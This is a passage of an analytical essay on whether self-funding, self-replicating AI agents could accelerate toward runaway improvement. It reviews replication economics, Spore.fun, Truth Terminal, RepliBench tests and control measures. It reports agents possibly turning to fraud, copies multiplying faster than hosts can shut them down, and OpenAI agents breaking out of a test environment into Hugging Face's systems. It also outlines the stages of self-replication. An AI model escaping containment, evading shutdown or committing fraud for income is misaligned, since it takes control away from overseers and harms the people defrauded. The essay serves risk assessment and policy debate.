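The 2.5 per cent figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects such as animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues give it as the success rate of one of the best agents at the time. Newer agents probably do better, but a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a profit if the agent also uses more compute. Qu and colleagues found no thorough test that measures both income and costs.

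An agent that makes a profit can save up to start a copy of itself. In a hypothetical example, each copy costs 30 dollars a day to run and earns 40, and starting a new copy costs 300 dollars. Each copy saves 10 dollars a day, so it can pay for a new one after 30 days. The number of copies then doubles every month, growing from one to 64 within six months.

The growth stops when the copies run out of paying work. If the available work is worth 4,000 dollars a day, 100 copies can earn 40 dollars each. After seven months there are 128 copies, which earn only 31.25 dollars each, so saving for another copy takes eight months instead of one. At 133 copies, income barely covers the computing bill.

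Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts something similar on freelance platforms, where agents would bid against each other until the work paid only enough for their "subsistence". Hyperdimensional considers running costs the only built-in limit on how many copies an AI can make of itself. Cheaper computing raises that limit but doesn't keep profits high for long. If the cost in the example halved, the same market would support 267 copies instead of 133, and their profits would disappear again.

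Agents might seek better-paid work, including crime. Both Hyperdimensional and Qu and colleagues expect some of them to do so, because an agent that adjusts its methods to raise its income could end up committing fraud even if its developer never intended it. That would be a serious problem even without fooming.

Computing costs could also rise. Wu reports that Chutes, the leading project on the Bittensor network, pays the owners of its computers 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers. These payments partly subsidize an agent that buys cheap compute from such a network. If the subsidy ended, the owners would have to charge far more or leave. An agent may also be able to rent much less compute than a network advertises. Another network, io.net, lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

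### More copies are not a better model

When a family of agents doubles every month, each copy is as able as the first, though the growth may look like fooming. In the growth equation, the agents' money increases compute (*C*), but algorithmic efficiency (*A*) rises only if they also do research.

But research takes time away from earning. In the example, a copy earns 40 dollars by working all day and needs 30 to stay online, so it can spend at most a quarter of its time on research. If it spends that much, it saves nothing towards another copy. The 64 copies could together do the work of 16 full-time researchers, but they would have no money left for experiments. At 133 copies, when competition has removed the profit, they can do almost no research.

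Training a successor would cost far more than these agents earn. Each participant in Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run with published details, needed chips that rent for about $50 an hour. Twenty participants would pay $24,000 a day, or more than $4 million over the run's six months. If the 64 copies did no research, they would together save $640 a day.

An agent could instead switch to a better model released by a company, but the progress would be the company's, as with a decentralised network. Its rivals could switch too, so it would gain a lasting advantage only by using the model better than they did. The revenue loop that helps AI companies grow could in principle work for agents, but only if they earned enough to pay for research that companies weren't already doing.

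Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays the agent's bills. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs but depends on one hosting company. At the third, it starts new copies faster than others can shut them down, and at the fourth it can also change its own strategies, tools and code. Even an agent at the fourth level may be unable to improve the model it runs on, so it could survive for years without getting closer to fooming.

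The third level depends on the budget as well as on the agent's technical skill. While the copies in the example double every month, hosting companies would have to shut down half of them each month to keep the number steady. At 128 copies, when each copy takes eight months to produce another, shutting down about one in nine each month would be enough. The remaining copies would then earn more and multiply faster, so the shutdowns would have to continue.

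### Who paid, and who held the controls

The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as an experiment in performance art. On the social network X, it asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money and received 50,000 dollars in Bitcoin. It also became linked with GOAT, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly as a joke or a bet). Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, write that the chatbot issued the coin, but Marino and Juels write that someone gave it a wallet that already contained GOAT. It then promoted the coin until its share was worth more than a million dollars. In either case, the money came from a donor and from speculators, and the chatbot had no obvious way to earn it again.

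Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, was a more deliberate attempt at self-funding. Each agent launches its own meme coin and uses the proceeds to rent trusted hardware. If the coin's total value reaches 500,000 dollars, the agent may produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin doesn't reach that value in time, the agent must delete itself. Phala, whose network hosts the agents, advertises them as evolving "without human intervention" and as a step towards human-level AI.

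Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months and interviewed two of its developers. The original agent had 2 offspring, and the generations after that numbered 6, 4 and 1. The last agent had no offspring. The average number of offspring per agent was 2 in the first generation, then 3, about 0.7, 0.25 and zero. As with a loop gain, the process died out after this average fell below 1. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about 114,000 dollars in its wallet. It had succeeded at funding itself, but that sum would have paid for less than five days of training on the scale of Covenant-72B.

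The offspring didn't get better at thinking either, because every agent used the same language model. Reproduction changed settings such as how often an agent posted, how its instructions were written and how it managed its coin. Selection could therefore produce agents that were better at promoting meme coins, but it couldn't improve the model. Two agents, named Adam and Eve, started with identical code and soon disagreed about whether people should have a say in the design of their offspring. Hu and Rong attribute the disagreement to the different conversations stored in each agent's memory.

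People intervened repeatedly, although the agents were advertised as autonomous. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice because traders' programs were buying up new agents' coins the moment they launched, leaving little for anyone else. The developers could also shut down any agent, and X could limit or suspend the accounts the agents needed to attract buyers. Trusted hardware protected the agents' keys, but the agents still depended on companies and customers.

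Later projects have made bolder claims. Conway Research released *Automaton* in February 2026, and its project page describes a self-improving, self-replicating agent that needs no human operator. Bankless' *Web 4 Cost of Autonomy* explains that the program checks its wallet regularly, saves money when the balance runs low, and stops when the balance reaches zero. The agent pays for its own computing, but its creator says he bought the servers that provide it. A post on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX says that Conway's private server also keeps the accounts and verifies the transactions. If so, whoever runs that server could stop every agent that relies on it.

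Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes an agent that holds a wallet in trusted hardware and automatically buys more computing time when its credits run low. It pays with users' contributions rather than money it has earned.

Few people have published both what an agent earned and what it cost. The clearest figures come from *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, an unverified blog post by samiopenlife written in the voice of an AI agent. The agent cost about 30 dollars a day to run and earned about 2 per cent of that. Publishing sites suspended or restricted its accounts, one marketplace for agents rejected every bid it made, and another never sent it any work. All five of its sources of income had failed within 40 days, and somebody else had to cover the remaining 2,320 dollars.

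In a more successful case, cited by Qu and colleagues, a developer reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. The agent would have lost $10 that week if computing cost $30 a day, but made $32 at the roughly $1 an hour that the AI company MiniMax reports for one of its models. That narrow profit could disappear if the blogging platform changed its rules or other agents copied the idea.

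These are only a few cases, and owners of profitable agents might keep quiet about them. But other reviews also found little evidence of agents that fund themselves for long. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) categorizes projects that combine AI agents and blockchains, and finds that the category for agents that support themselves with blockchain income has among the fewest projects. Qu and colleagues report that most existing agents of this kind depend on issuing meme coins. They still consider fully independent agents possible in the near term, because an agent would need to make a profit in only one narrow kind of work, and computing costs are falling. This is a reasonable argument that such agents could exist, but a much weaker guide to how many there would be or whether they would have money to spend on research.

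### Tests of self-replication

An agent would need more than money to survive without its developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests four kinds of skill: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or compute, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. The tests use simulated services wherever possible and examine each skill separately. By the Institute's account of what replication requires, a model that lacks any of these skills probably can't replicate itself, but one that has them all might still fail to combine them.

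In early 2023, the best model succeeded on less than 5 per cent of a selected group of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded on more than 60 per cent, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. The Institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

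Completing all the stages is harder than the average score suggests. If an agent had an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13 per cent of the time. It might be able to try again, but in the real world each failure could alert someone. But AI has improved a great deal since summer 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

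Cryptocurrency makes one of the stages easier. In the Institute's first round of tests, models handled cryptocurrency transactions well but failed completely at the identity checks that banks require. Marino and Juels note that METR, in its earlier tests for self-replication, checked whether a model could set up a Bitcoin wallet. They argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous ability, because an agent can use it to buy compute.

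An agent with the necessary skills may still not use them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hyperdimensional points out that they didn't copy their weights or look for computers elsewhere, so OpenAI could still have switched them off. This is better evidence of the agents' goals on that occasion than of their abilities.

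Hyperdimensional predicts that independent agents will appear whatever governments do, partly because some people intend to release them deliberately. A complete ban might push harmless agents into crime, so it proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier. Legitimate businesses could then refuse to deal with agents that had broken the law, and authorities could freeze their assets. This would work best against agents that need ordinary customers and hosting companies, as nearly all of today's do.

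A self-funding agent could foom only if it met all five conditions in the table at once. At present, different systems meet different conditions. The models that come closest to doing research run on their developers' computers, while the agents that hold their own money do no AI research.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the agent controls a copy of a capable model | Partly met | Anyone can download open-weight models, but the best ones lag behind the companies' private models |
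| Compute: it can run its copies and train a successor | Partly met | Agents can rent computers with cryptocurrency, but the money in Spore.fun's surviving agent would cover only days of a large training run |
| Income: it earns more than it costs to run, and keeps doing so | Partly met | One Spore.fun agent lasted at least several months on the sale of a meme coin; an agent that looked for ordinary work earned about 2 per cent of its costs |
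| Research ability: it can develop a better model without people | Unmet | The best AI systems still need people to choose research and correct mistakes; Spore.fun's agents changed only their settings |
| Persistence: it keeps running when others try to stop it | Partly met | Trusted hardware can protect an agent's keys, but hosts, platforms and developers could still shut agents down; models tested in 2025 struggled to keep copies running |
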